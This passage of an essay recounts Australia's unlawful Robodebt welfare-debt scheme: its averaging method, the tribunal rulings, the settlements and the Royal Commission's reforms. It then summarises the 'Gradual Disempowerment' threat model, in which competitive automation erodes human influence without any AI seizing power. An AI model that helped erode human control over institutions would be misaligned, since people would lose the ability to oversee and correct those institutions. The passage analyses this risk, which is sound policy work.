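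*Human checks and the burden of proof.* Officials had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for payslips, and got through about 20,000 cases a year. The online system could start that many in a week because it made recipients do the investigating, although the department was responsible for showing that someone owed money. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by a financial regulator, notes that the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old.

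Others could not respond at all because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exempt or help people whose files carried a marker of vulnerability, but these markers often lapsed. The Royal Commission recommended that they no longer expire automatically. A machine's permissions should expire unless someone renews them, since a missed renewal causes a delay. But a person's protections should stay in place until someone removes them, because a lapse can hurt someone who is already ill.

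APRA records that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt, and other rulings against the method followed. The department did not challenge his reasoning in a higher court, but it continued to average other recipients' incomes. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so most recipients could not learn that someone in their position had won. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but its advice stayed in draft.

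The scheme continued after these defeats because each one cancelled only a single debt. The government had also counted the expected savings in its budget, which made withdrawal expensive for ministers. In November 2019, nearly three years after the first wave of criticism, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. It also announced that it would no longer base debts on averages alone.

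The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing important tribunal rulings and creating a process for bringing them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended giving front-line staff better ways to report problems and pausing collection while someone disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows it to continue. These measures are sensible, but senior officials could still fail to act on what they are told. A mandate could go further and suspend the system automatically whenever a tribunal finds its method unlawful, until the office appeals successfully or changes the method.

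Mortgage Business reports that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The Albanese government, which was in opposition at the time, refers to more than 500,000 victims in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia). The counts probably differ because some include everyone affected and others only people who received or paid a demand. Some recipients went without food or fell deep into debt, and some died by suicide.

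In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging. Lawyers later reopened the settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new information. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, more than all the unlawful debts it raised.

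Personal accountability took just as long. The Royal Commission had used a sealed chapter to recommend investigating politicians and public servants. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the chapter became public only after nearly two and a half years, when all the investigations were complete.

### Losing influence without a bad handover

Australia could end Robodebt because courts, lawyers and officials outside the scheme could do their work without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could erode this kind of independence throughout society, even if no single handover to AI was a mistake and no AI system ever seized power.

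Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives people influence in addition to their votes. If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend on people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to citizens whose taxes they do not need. Competition adds pressure, since a company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in another, for example when companies that employ few people use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent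 loss of human influence.

The benefits office's fallback shows how this could happen on a small scale. It relies on borrowing four trained officials. If every department has automated the same work, none will have officials to lend, even though each director made a reasonable decision for her own office.

People might notice that they are losing control and resist. As long as AI systems do what their users want, voters could use them to follow what is happening and defend their interests. But noticing may not be enough if whoever stops delegating first loses. That is a serious problem for armies and for companies in fierce competition, but a much smaller one for courts, hospitals and benefits offices, which have few rivals and which a legislature can order to keep human staff.

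Critics can also point out that people can have power without being economically useful. Pensioners have considerable influence in most democracies because they vote and own property, and Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, remained democratic. These examples weaken the comparison with oil states. But people still run the institutions that count pensioners' votes and protect their savings, so the examples cannot show what would happen if AI systems ran those institutions.

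The claim is hard to test because it concerns the combined effect of many changes over a long time, and both slow and rapid automation could be interpreted as consistent with it. But parts of it can be measured. A legislature could ask every public office how many of its staff can still do the automated work by hand, add up the answers, and set a national minimum.
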